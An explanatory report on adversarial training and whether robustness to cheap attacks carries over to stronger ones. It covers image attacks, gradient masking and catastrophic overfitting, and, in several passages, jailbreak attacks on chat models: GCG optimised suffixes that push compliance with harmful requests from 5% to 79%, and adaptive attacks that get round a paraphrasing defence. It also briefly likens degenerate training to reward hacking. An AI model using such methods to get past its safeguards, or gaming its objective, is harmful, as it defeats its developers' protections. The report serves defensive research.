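# Does Training Against Weak, Cheap Attacks Protect Models From Strong Ones?

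## What is adversarial training, and what makes one attack weaker than another?

Adversarial training is a way of training machine-learning models to behave correctly on inputs that somebody has altered to make them fail. The developer runs an attack against the model during training, then trains the model to give the right answer on the inputs the attack produces. Every update changes the model, so inputs that fooled it earlier may no longer do so, and the attack has to run again on each new batch of data. Because they run so often, the attacks used in training are mostly fast approximations, whereas someone attacking the finished model can spend hours on a single input. Whether robustness to a fast attack carries over to a slower one is an old question for image classifiers and a newer one for language models. In this report, the training attack is the one used during training, and the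 test attack is the one used to measure robustness afterwards.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an altered input that makes a model fail. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed every pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to the eye, but the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints this example.

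Language models fail in a similar way. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses to plan a break-in to a computer network may write the plan if the same request ends in apparent gibberish. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, measured this on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The model complied with 5% of plain harmful requests, and with 79% when the requests ended in an optimised suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). These figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the defence should prevent.

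### A minimum over a maximum

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put adversarial training into the form researchers still use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, starts from the same objective.

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

In the formula, $x_i$ is one of $n$ training inputs, $y_i$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $L$ is the loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. The attacker picks a change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, called the threat model, to make the loss as large as possible. For images, this set is usually a box, meaning that each pixel value can change by at most $\epsilon$. For example, $\epsilon = 8/255$ allows a change of up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The developer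 then picks weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

A very small value of the whole expression would amount to a guarantee, because no allowed change could then fool the model. But the guarantee needs the true maximum, and for a deep network nobody has a practical way to be sure of finding it. The loss has many separate peaks inside the box, and a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, already has 3,072 numbers to vary. An attack returns the best point it happened to find, which for any input $x$ with label $y$ gives only a lower bound:

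$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta_{\text{attack}},\, y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Training pushes down the left-hand side of the inequality, and if the attack is good, the right-hand side comes down too. The inequality doesn't guarantee this, however, and the weights can also change in ways that defeat the attack but leave the worst case unchanged. In catastrophic overfitting, for example, a model suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack it trains on. Measurement has the same problem. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, can overstate but never understate the share that would survive the best possible attack.

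Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the approximation is good. They restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the peaks it reached had nearly equal losses. They conceded that this kind of search might miss isolated higher peaks.

In one simple case, logistic regression, the maximum can be computed exactly. The model scores an input as $w^\top x + b$, so a change $\delta$ shifts the score by $w^\top\delta$. The most harmful change within the box moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. For a CIFAR-10 image and $\epsilon = 8/255$, that is about 96 times the average size of a weight, so thousands of invisible changes to the image add up to a large change in the score.

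### The attacks and what they cost

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues, treats a deep network as if it were linear in this way. It computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original input, and takes one full-size step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, remark that the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) was designed to be "fast, rather than optimal". Its speed made adversarial training feasible, which had been impractical because earlier attacks needed a slow optimisation for every input. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut a classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Since they also measured this with FGSM, the result didn't show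 how the classifier would do against a stronger attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ means returning the point to the allowed set, which for the pixel box means clipping any value that has moved too far. The first point $x^0$ is usually a random one inside the box. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes ten steps as common practice for training on CIFAR-10 (PGD-10 for short) and uses a step size of $2/255$. Ten such steps can carry a pixel across the whole permitted interval, which is $16/255$ wide, wherever it started. Unlike FGSM, PGD computes a new gradient at each step. This helps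 where the loss surface curves, because the direction that looked best at the original input can be wrong halfway across the box. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) describes FGSM as a relatively inaccurate approximation of the inner maximum, and *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) expects PGD to yield more robust models because it approximates that maximum better.

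The extra accuracy requires more computation. Each attack step takes one forward pass through the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient, and the weight update takes one more pair. Training with $K$ attack steps therefore takes about $K+1$ pairs per batch, compared with one for ordinary training. FGSM training takes 2 pairs and PGD-10 training takes 11, so ten-step training takes about 5.5 times as much computation as one-step training.

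Actual ratios are a little lower, partly because an attack step needs no gradients for the weights. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists 780 minutes for ordinary training of a CIFAR-10 classifier and 5,418 minutes for seven-step training, a ratio of 6.9 rather than the 8 expected from the rule. Bartoldson and colleagues, using a somewhat different loss, put a ten-step iteration at nine times an ordinary one.

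AutoAttack is designed for testing models and takes far too much computation for ordinary use in a training loop. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) assembles it from four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. A third looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted label. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 randomly modified copies of the image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. One PGD version runs once for 100 steps, and the other runs nine times for 100 steps each, targeting a different wrong class each time, so these two alone can take 1,000 forward and backward passes per image.

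The standard compute-intensive attack on language models is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It searches for a suffix to append to a request. Tokens are discrete, so the search can't move in small steps, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens permits about $10^{90}$ different suffixes of length 20. GCG uses the gradient to pick out promising single-token swaps, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the best. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the original setting as 500 steps with 512 candidate queries each, or 256,000 queries for one suffix on one model. Jain and colleagues note that a single suffix can take hours on several GPUs, and they estimate that attacks of this kind take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers.

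Running full GCG on a batch of 64 requests would take over 16 million forward passes before a single weight update. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) therefore cuts the attack to five steps per training iteration in its method, R2D2. R2D2 still needs more than 100 GPU-hours for a model with seven billion parameters, according to *MIXAT* (2025).

A language model turns every token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. Instead of searching over words, a continuous attack adds a small perturbation to these vectors, or to the activations in later layers, using gradient steps much like those PGD takes on pixels. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) use ten steps in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. They count 20 passes per training example, against 2,570 for R2D2. On one A100 GPU, a weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 for R2D2,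 though R2D2's batches were four times as large. The attack is less realistic, because the perturbed vectors generally don't correspond to any text that someone could type.

| Attack | What it alters | Forward / backward passes per example |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | pixels | 1 / 1 |
| PGD-10 | pixels | 10 / 10 |
| AutoAttack, its two PGD versions only | pixels | up to 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Continuous attack, ten steps | token embeddings | 10 / 10 |
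| GCG, five steps (R2D2) | text suffix | 2,565 / 5 |
| GCG, original setting | text suffix | about 256,000 / 500 |

### Four ways for a test attack to be stronger

The amount of computation an attack uses is only one measure of its strength. A test attack can be stronger than the training attack in four ways: it can search the same set of allowed changes more effectively, search a larger set, make a different kind of change, or adapt to the defence. Training against an attack that uses little computation may protect a model against some of these stronger attacks but not others.

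The min-max formula covers attacks that are stronger because they search the same set of allowed perturbations better. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against seven-step PGD. It kept 50.0% robust accuracy under that attack and 45.8% when they gave the test attack twenty steps. Other improvements to the search matter more than extra steps. Croce and Hein found that the loss under ordinary PGD levels off after a few iterations, which makes the number of steps a misleading measure of strength. They compared attacks with equal budgets on 43 classifiers. Average robust accuracy was 54.8% under standard PGD with the usual loss, and 48.5% under an attack with self-adjusting steps and a different loss. Better searches can't lower the measured accuracy indefinitely, because a fixed model and a fixed set have one true robust accuracy, which the measurements approach from above.

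There is no such lower bound on accuracy when the attacker can choose from a larger set of changes than the one used in training. The MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues, trained with $\epsilon = 0.3$, resisted changes up to that size, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond it. A perfect training attack would not have helped, because the training objective did not include larger changes. Some errors on larger changes also do not reflect a flaw in the model, since an attacker who can move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture a uniform grey. Even at $8/255$, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small study with human subjects that about 10% of the images AutoAttack produces no longer fit their original labels.

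Language models have no natural counterpart to $\epsilon$. Jain and colleagues point out that no human checks the prompts, so keeping an attack invisible has little value, and they propose limiting the number of model evaluations instead. Under a fixed limit, allowing a larger set of attacks does not always help the attacker. When they also required GCG's suffixes to pass a filter for unnatural text, ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time and twenty-token suffixes 32%. There are more possible twenty-token suffixes, but the search covers a smaller fraction of them.

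An attack that makes a different kind of change from the training attack is harder to compare with it, because neither set of allowed changes contains the other. An image classifier may resist small changes to every pixel and still fail when the colours of the whole picture shift. In language, an attacker can add a suffix to a request or reword it. *MIXAT* describes rewordings, suffixes and embedding perturbations with one min-max formula, varying only the set of allowed changes. It also reports tests of R2D2, which trains on suffixes. The suffix attack GCG succeeded on 85% of requests against an undefended Zephyr-7B and on none against the R2D2 version. The success rate of persuasive rewordings fell only from 87.5% to 65%, but those of two other rewording attacks, TAP and PAIR, fell to 15% and 7.5%. Training on suffixes therefore gave some protection against rewordings, but how much depended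 on the attack. The same difficulty arises when a model is trained on continuous attacks and tested on text, because a suffix adds tokens and a perturbation of the existing ones does not.

Adaptation depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. AutoAttack and standard GCG are fixed recipes that run the same way against every model. Nasr and colleagues define an adaptive attacker as one who explicitly changes strategy to counter the defence's design and spends considerable resources doing so. For example, one defence from Jain and colleagues had a second language model paraphrase every prompt, which destroys an adversarial suffix. An attacker who knows this can search for an input that the paraphraser will turn into the harmful string. Jain and colleagues confirmed that GCG can find such an input when the attacker has the paraphraser's weights.

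Such an attacker can also use any of the other three advantages. Jain and colleagues expect that a truly adaptive attacker would respond to a classifier trained on bounded pixel changes by switching to another type of change. In the min-max formula, the attacker chooses $\delta$ after the developer has fixed the weights. In practice, the attacker also chooses the search algorithm then, and often the set $\mathcal{S}$.

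## How can a model resist its training attack without being robust?

In practice, developers replace the worst case in the min-max objective with whatever the training attack finds. Let $A(x,\theta)$ be the altered input that the attack returns when it runs on input $x$ against a model with weights $\theta$. Training then solves a different problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta,\, A(x_i,\theta),\, y_i)$$

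The weights now appear twice. They determine how well the model classifies the altered input and, because the attack follows the model's gradients, they also determine which altered input the attack produces. For a single input, the training loss splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta, A(x,\theta), y) \;=\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\;-\;g(\theta,x)$$

The gap $g$ is the amount by which the attack falls short of the worst case, and it is never negative. Training can lower the left-hand side by lowering the maximum, which makes the model more robust, or by widening the gap, which makes the attack worse at finding failures. Only a perfect attack rules out the second possibility, because its gap is always zero.

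Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that both outcomes are global minima of the training objective when the attack takes one step and the model is flexible enough. They call the one with the wide gap degenerate, and compare it to reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not want. No weight update is designed to produce this outcome, since each is computed as if the altered images were ordinary training data. But once the attack returns only harmless images, the loss is close to zero, so training does little to move the weights away from this outcome.

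The result is called gradient masking. Failures still exist inside the allowed set, but an attack can no longer find them by following the model's gradients. According to *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), the gradient may be too small or too noisy, or it may point in the wrong direction.

### Gradients that round to zero

The simplest case needs only two classes. Let the margin $m$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient with respect to the input is

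$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_x m$$

The factor in front is about 0.12 at $m=2$ and about $4\times10^{-18}$ at $m=40$. In exact arithmetic this shrinkage wouldn't affect FGSM, which uses only the sign of each entry. But in 32-bit arithmetic the factor can become exactly zero. Software often computes it as one minus the probability of the correct class, and the largest 32-bit number below 1 is roughly $1-6\times10^{-8}$. A probability of $1-4\times10^{-18}$ therefore rounds to 1, the factor becomes 0, and the sign step leaves the image unchanged.

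The attack may miss a failure that is close by. In the earlier logistic regression example, the worst allowed change lowers the margin by about 96 times the average size of a weight. If that average is 0.025 and the margin is 2, the margin can fall by 2.4, which is enough to flip the prediction. Multiplying all the weights and the bias by 20 leaves the prediction on every possible image unchanged, so the model is exactly as fragile. The margin is now 40 and can fall by 48. FGSM flipped the original model's prediction, but on the scaled model it computes a zero gradient and returns the clean image, so the loss on its output drops from about 0.9 to almost nothing.

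Defensive distillation is a similar case. This early defence trains a network with its logits (the scores before they become probabilities) divided by a large constant, then removes the division when the network is in use. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that this shrank gradients by factors of up to $10^{30}$, and presented the shrinkage as reduced sensitivity to changes in the input. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* instead attributed the small gradients to larger logits. With a constant of 100, the summed absolute size of the logits averaged 482, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network, and most gradients rounded to zero. Attacks that used a loss based directly on the logits succeeded 100% of the time. However, FGSM still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again, and they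 could not explain why.

Masking of this kind can occur without adversarial training or any other defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For two similar images, the gaps between the logits were about 98 and 37, and only the first gave a gradient of exactly zero. (Reaching zero took a larger gap than in the example above because their calculation kept the wrong class's probability as a separate number, which 32-bit arithmetic can represent down to about $10^{-38}$.) One ResNet-20 appeared 100% robust even when the attack could change every pixel by its full range. Computing the loss from the logits brought that down to 0%. At $8/255$, though, the same network resisted the attack even with the new loss, so the zero gradients made the first measurement worthless but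 didn't show that the network was weak at that limit. A second ResNet-20, trained on ambiguous marks as well, fell from 30.4% robust accuracy at $8/255$ to 0% when they changed the loss.

These failures are fairly easy to fix once someone notices them. Croce and Hein use a ratio of differences between logits as the loss, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes another fix, which is to rescale the logits so that the gap between the two largest is 1.

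### Gradients that point the wrong way

Training on a one-step attack can produce masking that rescaling won't fix. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) brought adversarial training to ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes. They trained an Inception v3 classifier on a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. With pixel changes of up to 16 on the 0–255 scale, the trained network was 73.9% accurate under this attack, close to its 77.6% on clean images, while an undefended network was 29.5% accurate. A multi-step version of the same attack reduced the trained network's accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the undefended one. Under a different multi-step attack, the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one, with 23.2% accuracy compared with 25.9%.

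When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with standard FGSM, the network was more accurate on attacked images (87.0%) than on clean ones (76.6%). FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds to the image carries information about that label. They concluded that the network had learned to classify images using this pattern, and called the effect label leaking. It disappeared when the attack took several steps or didn't use the true label.

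Kurakin and colleagues still expected one-step training to give some protection against black-box attackers, who don't have the model's weights. Such attackers can craft images on another model that may also fool the target. The multi-step attacks that broke the trained network transferred poorly. Of the images that fooled the source model under the strongest of these attacks, only 13% also fooled a second copy of Inception v3 trained from a different random start, compared with 56% for FGSM. The network therefore seemed reasonably safe from black-box attackers, because it resisted one-step attacks and the attacks it couldn't resist rarely transferred.

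Tramèr and colleagues tested the same network and found that this reasoning failed because the network's resistance to one-step attacks was misleading. On a standard Inception v3, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached. On the adversarially trained network, it reached 7%. Saturation could not explain this, since the trained network's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10). The problem was the gradients' direction. The loss curved sharply close to each image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss in the rest of the allowed set.

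A small random step is enough to leave those surroundings. Tramèr and colleagues used half the permitted change for random noise, computed the gradient at the new point, and used the other half for an ordinary one-step attack. The table gives their error rates on ImageNet for changes of up to $16/256$, including those for a third network they trained partly on attacks against other models.

| Test attack | Standard Inception v3 | Trained on one-step attacks | Trained partly on borrowed attacks |
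|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| Random start, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% | similar to one-step training |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | similar to one-step training |
| Worst of 20 attacks transferred from other models | 51.2% | 40.8% | 34.0% |

The random start raised the one-step-trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8% without any extra gradient computation. It also beat the two-step attack, which begins by following the misleading gradient, so for this network following the local gradient worked worse than moving in a random direction. Contrary to what Kurakin and colleagues had predicted, transferred attacks also did better than the one-step attack that used the network's own weights. One-step perturbations crafted on an undefended Inception v4 caused 36.3% errors.

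Tramèr and colleagues also found direct evidence that adversarial training had weakened the attack. An undefended Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the images when the one-step perturbations were crafted on the standard Inception v3, but 31.1% when they were crafted on the adversarially trained version. The Inception v4 was the same in both cases, so the perturbations themselves must have been weaker.

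In their test on MNIST, adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. The resulting classifier scored over 90% against the random-start attack but 18.0% against twenty-step PGD. Li and colleagues attribute catastrophic overfitting to the same kind of masking.

### Attacks borrowed from other models

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, uses other networks to generate some of the training attacks. These attacks are images $A(x,\phi)$, where $\phi$ stands for the fixed weights of another network. Changing $\theta$ has no effect on these images, so the model can't lower its loss by making them weaker and has to classify them correctly. It could still learn to handle only these particular images, which is one reason to use several other networks. For each batch, the method picks at random between the model in training and one of the other networks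 as the source of the attack. This can also take less computation than ordinary one-step training, because the developer can compute the other networks' gradients once in advance.

The gap between the one-step attack and the worst case narrowed. The one-step attack on Inception v3 reached 13% of the multi-step loss with two borrowed networks, up from 7%, and 18% with three. With two, the worst transferred attack caused 34.0% errors instead of 40.8%. On a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, it caused 27.0% instead of 34.5%. Adding a third borrowed network hardly improved Inception v3's results on transferred attacks (33.4%), and Inception v3's error under its own one-step attack rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues inferred that most of the benefit came from separating the attack from the model, and little from variety among the borrowed networks.

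They claimed robustness only against attackers without the weights, and their theoretical bound covers only future attacks that are on average not much stronger than those in training. The method did little against attackers with the weights. The random-start and multi-step attacks caused about as many errors as after plain one-step training, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also notes that the random-start attack gets around the defence.

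*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition, organised by Google Brain in 2017, that soon put the narrower claim to a public test. The Inception ResNet v2 model came first of 70 entries in the opening round, with 95.3% average accuracy under the submitted attacks and 97.9% on clean images. Its developers then released the weights, so later attacks could target it directly. In the final round, the defence with the best worst-case result added random noise to each image before passing it to this model, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack. That is much better than the overall winner, which fell to 11.8% on some attacks, but far below the model's first-round average of 95.3%, and the added noise may account for part of the result.

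### Defences that hide the gradient

In one-step training, masking arises by accident. Some defences break the gradient by design, whether or not their designers realise it, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the result obfuscated gradients. They distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because the defence rounds its input. The attacker can run the real model forwards and substitute a smooth approximation of the rounding when computing the gradient.
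- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices on each run, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages over many runs.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients often come from defences that process the input through a long loop before classifying it, which behaves like an extremely deep network. The attacker searches over a different set of variables and so avoids differentiating through the loop.

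Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, but not proven, to be robust against attackers who have the model's weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at $\epsilon=0.031$ (about $8/255$), and none of the attacks disproved its developers' claims. The other defence saved computation by combining one-step attacks with multi-step examples crafted in advance on an earlier model. It kept 15% accuracy at $\epsilon=0.015$, where PGD training keeps over 70%. To mask its gradients from PGD, a model would need them to be misleading along the attack's whole path and around its random starting points, which is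 presumably less likely to happen by accident. The classifier's true accuracy may still be below 47%, and Croce and Hein's AutoAttack later lowered the reported accuracy of nearly every defence they tested.

Training against a multi-step attack is also not enough if each step uses a bad gradient. One of the seven broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces every pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, which makes ordinary gradients unavailable. Its designers trained a network against a seven-step attack adapted to this encoding, and the network kept 80% accuracy under that attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using a smooth approximation of the encoding and reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below that of a PGD-trained network without the encoding. They attribute the shortfall to the comparatively weak training attack.

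### Warning signs

Masking often produces results that would be impossible, or at least very odd, if the test attack were working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five such results.

| Warning sign | Why it suggests that the attack is failing |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat multi-step attacks | More gradient steps over the same allowed set should help, unless the search gets stuck |
| Attacks without the weights beat attacks with them | An attacker who has the weights can also run every attack that doesn't need them |
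| Unlimited changes do not reach 100% success | Without a limit, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class |
| Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack missed | Following a useful gradient should work better than guessing |
| A larger limit does not increase success | The larger set contains every change in the smaller one |

The one-step-trained Inception v3 showed the first two signs. The ballot classifiers of Mahmood and colleagues showed the third, and one of them also showed the fifth, with accuracy under attack of 0% at a limit of $64/255$ and 45.3% at $255/255$. Athalye and colleagues suggest randomly sampling 100,000 or more points around an image.

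Other researchers have added checks for masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) looks for large differences between the results of similar one-step attacks, and reports signs of masking in both networks it trained on one-step attacks at $16/255$. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests a defence based on image compression by replacing the gradient of one component with random noise. The attack did about as well as before, which suggests that the real gradient contained little useful information. A smooth rise in the loss during an attack is weak evidence of robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), classifiers trained at $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.2$ had nearly identical loss curves under PGD, but their robust accuracy at 0.2 differed substantially.

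The five checks can expose a bad measurement, but a measurement that passes them can still be too high. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports all five for its own defence. Accuracy was 76.81% after one PGD step and 44.83% after forty, while forty-step attacks transferred from another model left it at 70.13%. Accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation limit grew, reaching 0% at the largest limit, and none of 100,000 random samples around the images that had survived PGD was misclassified. AutoAttack, with access to the same weights, still lowered accuracy to 39.43%, compared with 44.83% under forty-step PGD.

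## Why does training on a one-step attack suddenly stop working?

After one-step training failed against multi-step attacks on ImageNet, researchers largely dismissed it. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues still wrote that training on FGSM, with or without a random first step, made networks robust only to one-step attacks. A year later, Wong and colleagues used a one-step attack to train networks that resisted PGD. They also found that networks trained this way could lose all their robustness within a couple of epochs, or passes through the training images, and they named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

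### "Free" training and the random start

The revival grew out of a method for making multi-step training faster. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute the gradient for the pixels with little extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training uses each pass to update the weights and the perturbation together. It repeats this $m$ times on the same batch, so each image receives $m$ successive attack steps, and divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total computation constant. Each batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous one.

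With $m=8$, a CIFAR-10 classifier had 46.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. Seven-step PGD training gave 45.8% and took about seven times as long. With $m=2$, accuracy was only 33.9%. On ImageNet, two days of training on four GPUs produced a network with 40% accuracy under PGD.

Each step in free training is a full-size FGSM step, so Wong and colleagues asked why it worked when FGSM training did not. One difference was the starting point. A perturbation made for the previous batch has no obvious relevance to new images, so they guessed that the benefit came simply from starting somewhere other than the clean image. Their attack starts at a uniformly random point in the box and takes one step:

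$$\delta_0 \sim \text{Uniform}(-\epsilon,\epsilon), \qquad \delta = \text{clip}\big(\delta_0 + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y))\big)$$

The clipping keeps the result inside the box. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at $\epsilon=8/255$ against fifty-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Training attack | Step size $\alpha$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
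| FGSM from the clean image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Tramèr and colleagues had tried training with a random start, using noise of a fixed size and a half-size gradient step. Over ten runs on MNIST, Wong and colleagues found that this version averaged 34.6% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Uniform noise with a full step averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation below one point.

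They also used an exact solver on small MNIST classifiers to rule out another case of gradient masking. The solver computes the true share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. At $\epsilon=0.1$, this was 96.8% for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD training, so in this case the robustness was real. The solver could not handle their larger networks.

Training with the new attack gave a CIFAR-10 classifier 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes on one GPU. An ImageNet classifier reached 43% at $\epsilon=2/255$ in 12 hours, compared with 52 hours for free training, or 39 with lower-precision arithmetic. The weaker attack accounts for only part of the time saved on CIFAR-10, because Wong and colleagues also used lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. With the same changes, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17 minutes.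 Longer PGD training reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the best one-step run in the table reached 46.1%. Wong and colleagues therefore overstated their results when they concluded that one-step training is just as effective as PGD training.

### The collapse

Both one-step runs that ended at 0% had been robust earlier. Wong and colleagues caught the failure in time by running five-step PGD on a single training batch at the end of each epoch and halting training if the accuracy suddenly dropped. With this check, the runs kept 38.9% (clean start) and 40.4% (step of 16/255). A training batch can reveal the failure because catastrophic overfitting, unlike the ordinary kind, which shows up as a gap between the training images and new ones, reduces accuracy under PGD to zero on the training images as well. This happens because the network has overfitted to the attack.

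The random start often only postpones the collapse. *Fast is better than free* used short runs of 15 to 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that in longer runs the random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Whether training collapses also depends on the size of the allowed change, $\epsilon$. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021), plain FGSM training began to collapse when $\epsilon$ went above 5/255, and random-start training when it went above 8/255.

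The results also vary between runs. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than twenty methods under identical conditions for 100 epochs. Random-start FGSM averaged 43.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs. Free training averaged 44.3% and PGD training 50.5%, both with standard deviations below 0.2. (The PGD figure is for a version that averages its weights over time, as the benchmark's one-step methods also do. Without averaging, PGD training scored 44.3%.)

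### Why would a random start help?

Wong and colleagues suggested that the training examples need to cover the whole set of allowed perturbations. FGSM from the clean image moves each pixel up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, so the network never trains on smaller changes. In support, they found that PGD perturbations against collapsed networks lay farther from the edges of that set than PGD perturbations against healthy ones.

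Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested this by starting the attack from a random corner of the box and taking a step of $1.5\epsilon$. After clipping, every pixel has changed by $\epsilon$ or $\epsilon/2$, up or down, so the perturbations miss most values in the range. Training still didn't collapse, and the best network kept 42.7% accuracy under PGD, the same as with the uniform start, so the perturbations don't need to cover the whole box. Greater variety among the perturbations doesn't explain the benefit either. In another of their experiments, runs with equally varied perturbations before the collapse still collapsed at different times.

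*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different explanation. A random start followed by clipping makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over short distances. Consistent with this, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that at $\epsilon=8/255$, training with plain FGSM steps of 5/255 avoided the collapse and gave 36.4% accuracy under PGD, while steps of 6/255 gave 0.1%.

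But a perturbation's direction matters as well as its length. They also took random-start perturbations computed with smaller steps and stretched them to the full length of an FGSM perturbation. Training still didn't collapse with steps of up to $0.75\epsilon$, and these perturbations point less along the gradient's sign and more along the random starting direction. However, the runs whose perturbations followed the random direction most were also the least robust.

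Li and colleagues argue that the random start works mainly by helping the network recover after a collapse has begun. They trained with plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robustness dropped. The network recovered from several collapses, while ordinary random-start training collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. This shows a network can become robust without a random start, but it doesn't rule out that a random start also makes collapses rarer.

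### Failures partway along the step

After a collapse, a small change to the input can fool the network even when a larger change in the same direction does not. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) call this decision boundary distortion in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*.

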